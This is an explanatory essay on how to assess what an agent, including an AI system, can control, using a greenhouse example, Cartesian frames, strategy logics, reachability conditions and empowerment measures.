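# How to judge what an agent can control, and how that changes with its capabilities

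## What it means to control an outcome

An agent controls an outcome to the extent that the outcome depends on what the agent does. The agent may be a person, an animal, a company or an AI system, as long as it has more than one possible action. Its actual control is how much the outcome depends on its actions given how the world works. Its perceived control is how much its own beliefs imply the outcome depends on them. An agent can have more or less control than it perceives, and its perceived control guides what it does.

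Psychologists have studied control since the 1950s. *A Guide to Constructs of Control* (Skinner, 1996) sorts more than 100 of their terms by whether each concerns objective control, subjective control or the experience of control, and whether it concerns agents, means or ends. "Loss of control" is a familiar name for a risk in writing about AI, but *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) found that even long discussions of it often leave control undefined. A small example is enough to define the main terms.

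### The greenhouse

A caretaker looks after a greenhouse that holds a fresh tray of seedlings each night. At dusk it has two possible actions, turning the heater on or leaving it off until morning. The outcome we consider is that the seedlings survive. An outcome is a set of ways the world could turn out, so this one includes every night that the seedlings survive. The environment is everything that affects the outcome but that the caretaker does not choose, which here is the weather and the power supply. The horizon is the time the caretaker has to bring the outcome about, which here is one night.

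| Kind of night | Probability | Heater on | Heater off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.5 | seedlings survive | seedlings survive |
| Frosty, with power | 0.4 | seedlings survive | seedlings die |
| Frosty, with a power cut | 0.1 | seedlings die | seedlings die |

With the heater on, the seedlings survive with probability 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. With it off, they survive only if the night is mild, which has probability 0.5. The caretaker's influence over survival is the highest probability it can give that outcome minus the lowest, or 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

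A policy is a rule that says what the agent does in each situation it can recognise. "Heat every night" and "never heat" are policies. If the caretaker had a reliable frost forecast, it could also follow the policy "heat when frost is forecast", which would save the tray with the same probability of 0.9 but burn fuel on only half the nights. The caretaker's influence would still be 0.4, because influence doesn't account for expense. *Internality and the internalisation of failure*, a study of how people explain their failures, defines controllability more broadly, as how quickly, reliably and cheaply the available actions lead to desired outcomes. Influence covers only reliability, so an assessor who cares about speed or expense has to record them separately.

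Psychologists have traditionally measured control by subtracting one probability from another, but Cramer, Nickels and DeBlock (2023) defend a different measure in *Perceived Control in Multiple Option Scenarios*. Suppose a child must pick one of two closed hands, one of which hides a candy. If the child doesn't know which, each pick has a 0.5 probability of winning the candy, so the difference is zero. But the pick still determines whether the child gets the candy. Cramer et al. therefore measure control as the share of pairs of options that lead to different results. With two hands, the only pair differs, so the child has 100% control. With three options, two of which lead to the same result, two of the three pairs differ, so control is 67%.

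The rival measure does capture the fact that the child's choice makes a difference. But an assessor usually wants to know what an agent can reliably bring about, and the child has no policy that wins the candy more often than chance. Chin and colleagues similarly deny that anyone can reliably achieve the goal of winning the lottery without a way to cheat. If the child can peep before choosing, its influence rises from 0 to 1 although the candy has not moved, so an agent's control depends partly on what it can find out before it acts.

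### Control worked out from beliefs

A caretaker that thinks the power never fails counts all the frosty nights as nights with power. It computes a survival probability of 1.0 with heating and 0.5 without, but the true probability with heating is 0.9. Its perceived influence is therefore 0.5, while its actual influence is 0.4.

The two figures can be meaningfully compared only if the same measure produced both. In an experiment by Cramer and colleagues, almost 500 students chose among options marked A or B. One letter stood for two minutes of a dull box-filling task and the other for twenty, but the students did not know which was which. On a scale from 0 to 100%, they rated their control over how much time they would get. Students who could choose between A and B gave average ratings of 26 to 27%. Students with two identical options averaged 3% if they answered before choosing and 13% if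 they answered after. With four identical options, the averages were 22% and 26%, almost as high as for the choice between A and B.

Cramer and his co-authors conclude that people with control underestimated it and people without control overestimated it. The overestimates hold under either measure, since there is nothing to control when the options are identical. The underestimates exist only under the rival measure, because by the difference of probabilities every student had zero control and any rating above zero was too high.

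Several beliefs go into the calculation, and any of them can be wrong. One is about how the world works, such as the belief that the power never fails. Another is about what the agent itself can do. Haidt and Rodin's *Control and Efficacy as Interdisciplinary Bridges* (1999) recounts that the psychologist Albert Bandura separated these two kinds of belief, since a person may believe that an outcome depends on a certain behaviour and still doubt that he can perform it. Suppose a caretaker knows that heat saves seedlings but expects to get the burner lit only half the time, though it always succeeds. It computes 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7 with heating, and a perceived influence of 0.2. AI agents misjudge themselves too, and the obvious worry is that they are overconfident about their own success. *AgentTime* (2026), a set of experiments on whether agents can estimate and control their own running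 time, found that they still struggle to predict how long a task will take them.

An agent can also be wrong about which actions are open to it. A caretaker who wrongly believes the heater is padlocked computes an influence of zero and never checks whether it is. *Active sensing as control over sensory acquisition* (2026) distinguishes constraints that reduce the policies available to an agent from constraints on its authority to choose among them. A padlock on the heater removes a policy, whereas an owner who reserves the decision for herself removes the caretaker's authority but leaves the switch working.

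Finally, control depends on reach, the part of the world in which the agent's actions take effect. Suppose the switch in the caretaker's hand runs a heater in the greenhouse next door. The caretaker still computes an influence of 0.4 over its own tray, but its true influence is zero, and it is unknowingly warming the plants next door. An AI agent that wrongly believes it has no internet access makes a similar mistake.

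These errors can also cancel. A caretaker who thinks the power never fails, and who also thinks it can light the burner only 80% of the time, computes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 with heating and an influence of exactly 0.4, which is correct even though both beliefs are false. An assessor who checks only the total will miss both errors, and correcting just one of them will make the total wrong.

### What the errors cost

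The caretaker who trusts the power supply turns on the heater every night, as a better-informed one would, so its overestimate does no harm while the heater switch is its only decision. The overestimate does harm when someone offers it a battery that would keep the heater running through a power cut. The battery would raise the chance of survival from 0.9 to 1.0, but the caretaker declines it because it thinks survival is already certain. Over thirty nights it loses three trays on average, though it expects to lose none.

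Suppose a caretaker believes the heater does nothing for seedlings. Its perceived influence is zero, so it leaves the heater off to save fuel. It loses an average of fifteen trays in thirty nights, where heating would have cut the loss to three. This mistake is also harder to discover than overconfidence, because half the trays survive, as the caretaker expected, and its own record contains no evidence that heating would have helped. The overconfident caretaker finds a dead tray about one morning in ten, which gives it a reason to ask why.

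The same thing can happen to animals. Haidt and Rodin describe experiments in which dogs that had received unavoidable electric shocks later failed to learn to escape shocks in a box where escape was possible. Dogs that had not received the earlier shocks learned easily. Martin Seligman and Steven Maier thought the first dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered, and had wrongly applied that lesson in the box.

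People's beliefs about their control can also change how well they perform. Haidt and Rodin report an experiment in which people received false results from a contest of muscular strength, which raised some people's confidence and lowered others'. Those with raised confidence then showed more endurance at a different task. After a failure, they tried harder, while those with lowered confidence did even worse. This makes it harder to separate actual from perceived control in people, because the belief is one of the causes of the outcome. Chin and colleagues distinguish between what a system can do and what it will do. A heating system may be able to warm a room in a blizzard but fail to do so because its settings never allow full power. An agent that underrates itself may similarly perform below its capacity, and an assessor who looks only at its performance will underrate it too.

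### Success, causation, responsibility and feeling

When the caretaker heats and the tray survives, the heating may not be what saved it. The chance of survival with heating is 0.9, and 0.5 of that comes from mild nights, so in five such cases out of nine the seedlings would have survived anyway. Chin and colleagues exclude the extreme case by requiring that a goal must not be a foregone conclusion. For example, someone whose goal is that the sun should rise tomorrow will succeed without having any control over the outcome.

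Success can also come from luck. In *The contours of control*, a philosophical account of control, Shepherd (2013) imagines Frankie, a hopeless batter who shuts his eyes, swings hard and hits a home run. Shepherd would measure Frankie's control by varying the circumstances, such as making the ball a little faster or an inch higher, and seeing how often Frankie hits another home run. An agent's degree of control is its success rate over a large and well-chosen set of circumstances in which it tries. A darts player who hits the bullseye in 11 of 100 throws has a degree of control of 0.11. If 46 of the throws land within an inch of the bullseye, his degree of control is 0.46 by that looser standard.

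An agent's influence on an outcome is its success rate minus how often the outcome would have happened without the action. For darts, the subtraction hardly matters, because a dart that nobody throws never reaches the board. For the seedlings, it lowers the figure by 0.5.

Causing an outcome once is also different from controlling it. Frankie's swing caused his home run, and on a frosty night with power, heating causes the tray to survive. But these are facts about one swing and one night. The influence of 0.4 describes what the caretaker could count on at dusk, before it knew what kind of night it would get.

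Responsibility requires control, but it also depends on other things, such as what the agent knows. Shepherd holds that an agent that cannot exercise any control cannot act responsibly. But two caretakers may have the same influence of 0.4 when only one of them has heard that there is a heater, and few people would blame them equally for a dead tray.

*Naturalizing Sense of Agency with a Hierarchical Event-Control Approach* reviews a family of psychological models in which the feeling of being in control comes from a match between the result an agent predicts and the result it gets. A caretaker who runs the heater on a mild night and finds the tray alive gets this match, even though the heater made no difference. In the experiment by Cramer and colleagues, students gave higher ratings of control the more likely they thought they were to get the short task. Psychologists use the term "illusion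 of control" for the belief that one controls an outcome that is really due to chance.

### Who controls what, at which level and for how long

Chin and colleagues propose that being in control means being able to set goals that one could plausibly attain and that would not come about anyway, and then to attain them reliably. They add that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, so "the caretaker has control" is an incomplete claim. An agent may control a goal but not one of its sub-goals. For example, a delivery company can control whether parcels arrive on time without controlling how each driver takes a bend. In the greenhouse, the owner decides whether there is a heater, and the caretaker decides whether it runs. The caretaker controls the switch almost completely, the tray's survival in part, and the nursery's profits hardly at all.

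Their account includes time through reaction speed rather than as a separate axis. For example, a thermostat that runs once a day may let a room grow cold between readings. But any claim of control should also state its time horizon, because the horizon can change the answer completely. Suppose the caretaker has ten independent nights. If the outcome is that every tray survives, its probability is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, with constant heating and about 0.001 with no heating, so the influence is about 0.35. If the outcome is instead that at least one tray survives, with the same heater, weather and caretaker, it is almost certain under either policy, and the influence falls to about 0.001.

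The assessor must therefore write down the agent, the outcome, the level and the horizon before starting an assessment. The assessor then works out what the agent can ensure or prevent whatever the environment does, and measures how much control it has where it can do neither. In some cases, the assessor must also decide whether a correlation between an action and an outcome counts as control when the action does not cause the outcome. The greenhouse example gives the probabilities, but in other cases the assessor has to estimate them from experience, and then work out what each tool or skill adds. If the agent is an AI system, the assessor can also ask it what it expects to achieve and test the answer. The assessor then checks each belief the agent acts on, and reviews the whole assessment whenever the agent or its surroundings change.

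## Working out what an agent can ensure or prevent

Sometimes, as in the greenhouse, an assessor knows every option an agent has and what each would lead to in every circumstance. The assessor can then use a table to work out what the agent can ensure or prevent, without experiments or estimates.

### Rows, columns and cells

Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, a set of slides from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines the kind of table the calculation needs. A Cartesian frame has three parts: a set A of options for the agent, a set E of possible environments, and a function that takes an option a and an environment e and returns the world a·e that results. In the table, each row is an option, each column is an environment and each cell is a world. Here is the greenhouse as a frame:

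| | Mild | Frosty, with power | Frosty, with a power cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater on | seedlings survive | seedlings survive | seedlings die |
| Heater off | seedlings survive | seedlings die | seedlings die |

The cells show only whether the seedlings survive. But a world also includes the weather and the position of the switch, so the six cells represent six different worlds.

A Cartesian frame contains no probabilities and no prediction of what the agent will do. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) takes it as basic that the agent can freely choose any of its options. Even for Newcomb's problem, where the environment is correlated with the agent's choice, a frame lists only the world that results from each pairing of an option with a possible environment.

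Garrabrant's definitions compare an outcome, written as a set of worlds S, with the rows:

- S is ensurable if at least one row lies entirely inside S. In symbols, there is an a in A such that, for every e in E, a·e is in S.
- S is preventable if at least one row lies entirely outside S, so that there is an a such that, for every e, a·e is not in S.
- S is controllable if it is both ensurable and preventable.

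The caretaker cannot ensure that the seedlings survive, because they die in one cell of the "heater on" row, the power cut, and in two cells of the "heater off" row. The caretaker cannot prevent their survival either, because that would require a row in which they always die, and they survive a mild night in both rows. The caretaker still has an influence of 0.4 over their survival.

The caretaker can still ensure other things. Six worlds make 2⁶ = 64 possible outcomes, and the caretaker can ensure the 15 that contain at least one of the two rows. For example, heating ensures that the seedlings survive unless there is a power cut, and leaving the heater off ensures that they die unless the night is mild. Only two of the 64 outcomes, the switch being on and the switch being off, are controllable.

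An outcome can also be ensurable without being preventable, or the reverse. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild describe a driver who can take the highway, which is always fast, or a seaside road, which has a good view in sunshine but makes her late in rain. She can ensure an on-time arrival by taking the highway, but she can't prevent one, because the seaside road makes her late only if it rains. She can prevent a good view but can't ensure one. If she discovers a country road that has a good view in all weather, the view becomes controllable.

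An assessor who examines two components separately and finds no control in either cannot conclude that someone who chooses between them has none. Suppose one operator can always open a valve, but the valve sometimes jams when he tries to close it. Another can always close it, but it sometimes jams when she tries to open it. Neither operator controls whether the valve is open, but a manager who decides which of them to send does. Mistakes are easy to make when combining such results. *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (Garrabrant, 2020) originally claimed that an agent who can choose between two frames controls exactly what it would control in one or the other. Garrabrant deleted the claim after a reader, Ramana Kumar, posted a counterexample.

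### Choosing what counts as a world and as the agent

The answer also depends on how finely the frame describes the world. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild give the example of a set of worlds that distinguishes what Amy eats for lunch but not the colour of her socks. If the greenhouse frame records only whether the seedlings live, it has two worlds, and the caretaker controls nothing. If the frame also records the position of the switch, the caretaker controls two outcomes. The caretaker's abilities are the same in both cases, but the coarser frame cannot express the outcomes the caretaker controls. An assessor should therefore check that the worlds include every distinction the question depends on before concluding that an agent controls nothing.

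We can also choose where to draw the boundary between agent and environment. Suppose power cuts happen only when the electricity company decides on them. If we treat the caretaker and the company as one agent, its options include "heat, and keep the power on". Every outcome in that row is survival, so the combined agent can ensure survival, which the caretaker can't do alone. It still can't prevent survival, because it can't control whether the night is mild, and a mild night leads to survival whatever it does.

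*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that even whether something counts as an agent depends on such a choice, because each of four conditions for agency depends on the frame. It leaves the principles for choosing a frame to further research. In practice, an assessor should draw the boundary around whatever the decision concerns. An owner deciding whether to hire the caretaker should treat the electricity company as part of the environment, since the hire won't give her any say over the company.

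### What the agent can observe

If the caretaker has a reliable frost forecast, the frame gains two rows, "heat only if there is frost" and "heat only if it is mild". Garrabrant uses such conditional policies to define observation. An outcome S is observable if, for any two options the agent has, it also has an option that gives the same result as the first in the worlds in S and the same result as the second in all other worlds. The forecast makes frost observable because it lets the caretaker decide separately whether to heat on frosty nights and on mild ones, which was impossible before.

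The number of ensurable outcomes rises from 15 to 21, and the number of controllable ones from two to four. The two new controllable outcomes are that the heater is on exactly when there is frost and that it is on exactly when there is no frost. The agent still can't ensure or prevent survival, because the forecast doesn't restore the power or make a mild night cold.

Garrabrant also proves that no outcome is both controllable and observable, as long as the frame has at least one column. Suppose the caretaker could observe, before choosing, whether the seedlings would survive, and could also control whether they did. It could then adopt the policy "if they are going to survive, kill them, and if they are going to die, save them". No world is consistent with that policy. The agent's choice therefore cannot alter an observable outcome in any column. Frost meets this requirement, but survival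 doesn't because on a frosty night with power it depends on the switch.

An assessor can check a list of an agent's abilities by looking for any outcome that appears both as something the agent responds to and as something it controls. If there is one, the list probably treats outcomes at two different times as one. For example, a caretaker may respond to the temperature at dusk and control the temperature at midnight, which are different outcomes.

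### The meteor problem

Awkwardly, this definition implies that an agent controls nothing if there is even one possible environment in which its choice makes no difference. In Garrabrant's example, an agent knows whether there will be rain or sun and decides whether to carry an umbrella. It controls four outcomes, such as whether it has an umbrella exactly when it rains. Garrabrant then adds a third column, in which a meteor strikes and the agent is never born. The agent now controls nothing, because a controllable outcome needs one row entirely inside it and another entirely outside it. Every row now includes the meteor world, which can't be both inside and outside the outcome.

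The same thing happens in the greenhouse if we add a column for a storm that flattens the building before dusk. The caretaker can then no longer control even whether the switch is on, because in that column there is no switch. It can still ensure the weaker outcome that, if the greenhouse is standing, the switch is on. But it can't prevent that outcome, which is trivially true when the storm strikes. This holds however unlikely the storm is, even if its chance is one in a billion.

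Garrabrant's fix is to delete the event's column from the frame and report what the agent controls assuming the event does not happen. Assuming no meteor strikes, the agent with the umbrella again controls its four outcomes.

This works, but an assessor who can delete any column can credit the agent with too much control. If the assessor deletes the mild nights and the power cuts, the caretaker has complete control over survival. In general, if only one column is left, the agent controls every outcome that is true in one of that column's cells and false in another. "Controllable on some assumption" therefore means only that the agent's choice would make a difference in some circumstance, so the assessor also has to justify the assumption.

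One good justification is that the event would leave all the options under consideration equally good, so deleting its column can't change which option is best. The storm passes this test for any decision about the heater. The power cut also passes it if the caretaker is only deciding whether to heat, because the seedlings die either way. But it fails if the caretaker is deciding whether to accept a battery, since the battery is useful only in a power cut. So whether the assumption is legitimate depends on the decision.

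The assumption is also unsafe if the agent's own actions could cause the event. Suppose that on some nights the wiring is weak, and turning on the heater cuts the power to a pump the seedlings need. If the assessor assumes there are no power cuts and deletes those nights, the frame loses the cases in which heating does harm.

A result should include the assumptions it depends on, even legitimate ones, and preferably their probabilities. For example, "the caretaker controls survival on frosty nights with power, which are 40% of nights" is true and useful, but it becomes false if the condition is dropped.

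### Guarantees and probabilities

The meteor problem arises because a guarantee has to hold in every column. We could instead require only that the agent bring about the outcome with high enough probability. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) extends Cartesian frames to several agents and introduces a notion of this kind called manageability. An agent can manage an outcome if it can ensure that outcome with certainty θ, given that the other agents behave in particular ways.

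If we apply a threshold like this to the weather and the power supply, the caretaker can bring about survival at θ = 0.9 but not at θ = 0.95. Its best way to prevent survival is to leave the heater off, which kills the seedlings with probability 0.5. For control in both directions, the threshold must be above 0.5. Otherwise an agent that only watches a fair coin would count as controlling it, since heads and tails each come up half the time whatever the agent does.

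The main argument for the probabilistic standard is that it accounts for how likely each column is, so a one-in-a-billion storm barely changes the result. The probabilistic standard also distinguishes a caretaker that saves 90% of trays from one that saves 51%, while the worst-case standard classes both as unable to ensure survival.

The worst-case standard has other advantages. It requires no probabilities, which are often hard to estimate for rare events, and its guarantees still hold when the task is repeated. An agent that can ensure survival on any one night can ensure it for ten nights in a row, whereas the caretaker's 0.9 chance for one night falls to 0.35 over ten.

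Most importantly, a guarantee still holds when someone is trying to defeat the agent. Suppose a rival nursery can cut the greenhouse's power whenever it likes. The 10% figure for nights with a power cut no longer applies, because it comes from a time when nobody was cutting the power deliberately. The rival can't change the weather, though, so the assessor can assume the worst case for the power and keep the probabilities for the weather. The seedlings then survive only on mild nights, with probability 0.5, whether or not the caretaker turns on the heater, so the caretaker's influence falls from 0.4 to zero.

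This mixed calculation seems the most sensible one when part of the environment is hostile. Where nobody is choosing the column, probabilities are usually more informative than the worst case. The worst-case standard also depends on assumptions, because "whatever the environment does" covers only the columns that the assessor listed, and nobody lists every possible disaster. The greenhouse table, for example, has no column for a meteor strike.

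### The safe

The definition of "ensurable" requires a single option that works in every environment. This is easy to confuse with the weaker condition that each environment has some option that works. A safe with a three-digit code shows the difference.

Suppose a safe has 1,000 possible codes, and a burglar who doesn't know the code can try one of 1,000 entries. For every code e there is an entry a that opens the safe, but no single a opens it for every e. In the frame, the safe opens only along the diagonal, so every column contains a cell in which it opens, but no row consists entirely of such cells. The burglar therefore cannot ensure that the safe opens. If leaving it alone is also an option, he can prevent himself from opening it.

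The probabilistic standard gives much the same verdict here. If all codes are equally likely, the burglar's best chance is 0.001.

If someone shows the burglar the code before he chooses, his options include the policy "enter the code I was shown". This one policy opens the safe whatever the code is, so he can now ensure that it opens. As with the child who peeps before picking a hand, only the burglar's information has changed.

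More time has a similar effect. If each attempt takes ten seconds and the safe never locks him out, the burglar can try all 1,000 codes in just under three hours. "Try every code in order" is a single policy that works for every code, so he can ensure that the safe opens within three hours. In one hour he can make 360 attempts, so his probability of opening it is 0.36. If the safe locks permanently after three wrong codes, his probability is 0.003 however long he has.

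### Having a winning action and knowing which it is

Suppose the code is 417. The burglar is physically able to enter 417, which would open the safe, so in one sense he can open it. In another sense he can't, because he doesn't know the code.

Logicians have made this distinction precise for agents that take many actions in sequence. They usually start with alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), a formal language for stating what agents can achieve by strategy. *An Epistemic Strategy Logic* (2014) describes ATL as covering the effects of one group's choices against all possible responses by its adversaries. ATL therefore extends the idea of an ensurable outcome over time.

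If the agent always knows the state of the system, the calculation is straightforward. It starts with the set of states in which the outcome already holds, then repeatedly adds every state from which the agent has an action that leads into the set whatever the other agents do. When there are no more states to add, the set contains exactly the states from which the agent can ensure the outcome. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016) notes that the time required grows only in proportion to the number of transitions in the model times the length of the formula being checked.

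An agent that can't see everything has fewer strategies. *The Expressive Power of Epistemic μ-Calculus* (2014) explains the standard restriction, which is that a strategy must choose the same action in any two situations the agent can't tell apart. Logicians call such strategies uniform. The restriction rules out "enter whatever the code is" for a burglar who can't see the code, but it allows "enter 417", which requires no information about the code.

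*Fixpoint Approximation* therefore distinguishes two kinds of ability. An agent has objective ability if it has a strategy that succeeds from the actual state. It has subjective ability if a single strategy succeeds from every state it considers possible, so it knows the strategy works. If the code is 417 and the burglar doesn't know it, he has the objective ability to open the safe in one attempt, but not the subjective ability. Once he learns the code, he considers only the actual state possible, and the two kinds of ability coincide for a simple goal such as opening the safe.

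For most purposes, an assessor should use subjective ability to judge what an agent can reliably do now. Objective ability matters for security because it shows what the agent could do if it learned one more fact. A bank that tests only whether burglars can open the safe today will miss the danger from a note with the code on it. Knowing another agent's strategy can be just as useful as such a note. A burglar who has the owner's phone number and knows that she always uses its last three digits as the code has only one column to consider instead of 1,000. *An Epistemic Strategy Logic* adds a way to refer to the strategy a player is actually using, which most earlier logics of this kind lacked.

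What an agent can ensure also depends on its memory. *Model Checking Strategic Abilities in Information-sharing Systems* (2022) distinguishes strategies that use the full history of moves from memoryless ones, which use none of it. Suppose the burglar forgets each attempt as soon as he has made it, and the safe looks the same every time. He can't tell his attempts apart, so a uniform strategy must enter the same code each time. If that code is wrong, he will never get in. He could do better by choosing codes at random, which would give him about a 63% chance of getting in within 1,000 attempts. But a burglar who remembers which codes he has tried is certain to succeed by then. An AI agent that starts each attempt without a record of earlier ones has the same limitation as the forgetful burglar.

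*An Epistemic Strategy Logic* points out that checking ATL statements is undecidable for agents that combine imperfect information with perfect recall, so no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. Algorithms do exist for some restricted classes of system. For most other systems, an assessor has to simplify the model or settle for showing that one particular strategy works.

Philosophers have reached similar distinctions by thinking about the word "can". Anthony Kenny observed that a person can draw a card that is either red or black from a shuffled, face-down pack, but doesn't have the ability to draw a red one or the ability to draw a black one. The same is true of what an agent can ensure, since every outcome in a row may be red or black without all of them being red or all of them being black.

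Philosophers also disagree about what knowing how involves. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argue that knowing how to do something means knowing, of some particular way, that it is a way to do it. On this view, the burglar doesn't know how to open the safe, although he knows that some entry would open it. Gilbert Ryle had argued earlier that knowing how is not a matter of knowing facts. His view fits skills better than it fits cases like the safe. A new caretaker, for example, can memorise every step for lighting a burner and still fumble it half the time. Knowing how also doesn't guarantee being able to act, since a pianist with two broken arms can't play but presumably still knows how.

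An assessor doesn't need to settle this debate, but shouldn't treat knowledge of the right action as proof that the agent can perform it. A computer program may also have the necessary information and not use it. For example, its memory might contain a letter from which it could deduce the code. If its usual way of solving problems never leads it to read the letter, it will fail to open the safe, even though it can enter the right code and has the evidence to work it out.

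### Reaching a state

The tables so far have had a few distinct options, but many real systems have quantities that vary continuously, such as temperatures, which an agent adjusts repeatedly. In control theory, the branch of engineering that studies such systems, a state is reachable if some sequence of inputs takes the system there. If there are no disturbances, the system is a Cartesian frame with one column, in which each sequence of inputs is a row and each reachable state is ensurable.

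Suppose a vector x of n numbers describes the state of a system, and an agent chooses a number u as input at each step. If the system is linear, the next state is Fx + Gu, where the matrix F describes how the state changes without input and the vector G describes how the input affects it. Starting from x = 0, the agent can reach any multiple of G in one step. In two steps it can reach any combination of G and FG, because the second step multiplies the result of the first by F. In n steps it can reach any combination of G, FG and so on up to Fⁿ⁻¹G. Further steps don't let it reach any new states, because Fⁿ is always a combination of the lower powers of F.

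This gives the engineer Rudolf Kalman's rank condition. The agent can reach every state if and only if the matrix formed by placing G, FG, …, Fⁿ⁻¹G side by side has rank n, which means that n of its columns are linearly independent. Engineers call such a system controllable, but Garrabrant uses the word in a different sense.

Let the first variable be the temperature of the air in the greenhouse and the second the temperature of the soil, both in degrees above what they would be without heating. The input u is how many degrees the heater adds to the air in an hour. Suppose that the soil is sealed off from the air:

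- next air = 0.5 × air + u
- next soil = 0.8 × soil

Here G = (1, 0) and FG = (0.5, 0). Both vectors point in the direction of the air temperature, so the rank is 1 and the system fails the test. The heater can warm the air but can never affect the soil.

Now remove the seal, so that the air warms the soil:

- next air = 0.5 × air + u
- next soil = 0.2 × air + 0.8 × soil

G is still (1, 0), but FG is now (0.5, 0.2). These vectors point in different directions, so the rank is 2 and the system passes. The heater still acts directly only on the air, but the air warms the soil. For example, to make the air three degrees warmer and the soil one degree warmer after two hours, the agent adds 5 degrees in the first hour and 0.5 in the second.

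The condition puts no limit on the inputs. Suppose the target is soil one degree warmer and air at its original temperature. The calculation gives 5 degrees of heating in the first hour and 2.5 degrees of cooling in the second, but a heater can't cool. Or suppose the air barely warms the soil, so that the coefficient is 0.0001 instead of 0.2. The rank is still 2, but warming the soil by one degree within two hours would require 10,000 degrees of heating in the first hour. The condition also doesn't guarantee that the system can stay in a state once it gets there. If the soil is one degree warmer and the air is back at its original temperature, an hour later the soil will be only 0.8 degrees warmer than it was originally, whatever the heater does.

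The rank condition also ignores noise. Suppose draughts and other disturbances can change each temperature by up to 0.1 degrees every hour. In terms of frames, the environment now has many columns, and the agent can no longer ensure any exact temperature. With a two-hour plan fixed in advance, it can ensure only that the air ends up within 0.15 degrees of its target and the soil within 0.2, yet the rank is unchanged. Measures that allow for noise, such as empowerment, give a degree of control rather than the rank condition's pass or fail.

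The result also depends on the model's accuracy. If the soil is sealed off but the assessor's measurements put the coefficient at 0.0001, the system passes a test that it should fail. This is likely to happen often, because an estimated coefficient is almost never exactly zero. It's more informative to calculate how much heating a target would require and then check whether the heater can supply it.

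## Measuring how much an agent controls

Few agents can ensure or prevent an outcome in every environment, so an assessor usually needs to measure how much control an agent has. Influence is one such measure, and it is 0.4 for the seedlings' survival, but it applies to only one outcome at a time. A caretaker with twenty switches and vents can affect thousands of outcomes, and the assessor may not know which will matter. Several measures summarise an agent's control over many outcomes in a single number, but they can give very different results when used to judge which of two agents has more control.

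### Information in bits

Most of these measures use entropy, which describes how hard an uncertain quantity is to predict. If a quantity S takes each value s with probability p(s), its entropy in bits is H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s). A result that is certain has an entropy of 0, and a fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. Without heating, the seedlings survive with probability 0.5, so their survival has an entropy of 1 bit. With heating, the probability is 0.9 and the entropy falls to 0.469 bits.

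Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For an action A and a result S, it is I(A;S) = H(S) − H(S|A), where H(S|A) is the average entropy of S once A is known. Suppose the caretaker tosses a coin each dusk to decide whether to heat. The seedlings survive on 70% of nights, so the entropy of the result is 0.881 bits. Once the heater setting is known, the entropy is 0.469 bits on half the nights and 1 bit on the other half, or 0.734 bits on average. The mutual information is the difference, 0.147 bits.

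This figure depends on how often the caretaker heats. If it heats every night, the mutual information is zero because the setting never varies. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the highest mutual information that any choice of action probabilities can give. Engineers use it to find how fast a noisy line can reliably carry messages. The heater's capacity is about 0.148 bits, which the caretaker reaches by heating at random on about 54% of nights. If the caretaker used living and dead trays to send a long series of yes-or-no answers in code, it would need about seven trays per answer.

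Two effects with the same influence can have different capacities. If the heater raised the probability of survival from 0 to 0.4, instead of from 0.5 to 0.9, the influence would still be 0.4, but the capacity would rise to 0.246 bits, because a single living tray would now prove that the heater was on. Capacity also doesn't depend on the direction of the effect. A heater that lowered the probability of survival from 0.9 to 0.5 would have the same capacity as the real one.

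### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv applied this idea to agents in 2005 and called the result empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, describe it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its own later sensor readings:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(Aₜ; Sₜ₊₁)

Here Aₜ is the action the agent takes now and Sₜ₊₁ is what it observes at the next step. If every action has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. A robot on an open floor of squares can stay put or move one square in any of four directions. It has five possible positions after one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. At the end of a corridor it can only stay or go back, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

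The probabilities in the formula must describe what happens when someone sets the action, not what usually accompanies it. Salge and his co-authors therefore require the assessor to rule out any common cause of the action and the result. For example, a caretaker with a frost forecast might heat only on frosty nights. It would then lose a fifth of the trays on heated nights and none on other nights, so its log would make the heater look harmful.

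When results are uncertain, the assessor has to search for the action probabilities that give the highest mutual information. The standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, set out for this purpose:

1. Give every action the same probability.
2. For each action a, work out how far its results differ from the average results of all the actions: d(a) = Σ p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)]. Here p(s) is the overall probability of s under the current action probabilities.
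3. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power d(a), then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the average of d(a), weighted by the action probabilities, stops changing. That average is the estimate of capacity.

In the greenhouse, the first pass gives d = 0.168 for heating and 0.126 for not heating, with a weighted average of 0.147. Step 3 then raises the probability of heating from 0.5 to 0.507. After many more passes the probability settles near 0.54, where both values of d equal the capacity, 0.148. At every stage the true capacity lies between the weighted average and the largest d, so the assessor can see how far off the estimate might be.

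Salge and colleagues note that the algorithm can't raise a probability that starts at zero, because step 3 only multiplies. If the assessor leaves an action out at the start, the algorithm will never add it, however many passes it runs.

Searching for the best action probabilities can make a large difference. Jung and colleagues imagine an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent picks all 100 equally often, the mutual information is only about 0.05 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The capacity is about 0.69 nats (exactly 1 bit), because the best distribution gives half the probability to the last action and divides the other half among the 99 duplicates. The agent has only two distinct choices, so the capacity is the same however many duplicates there are.

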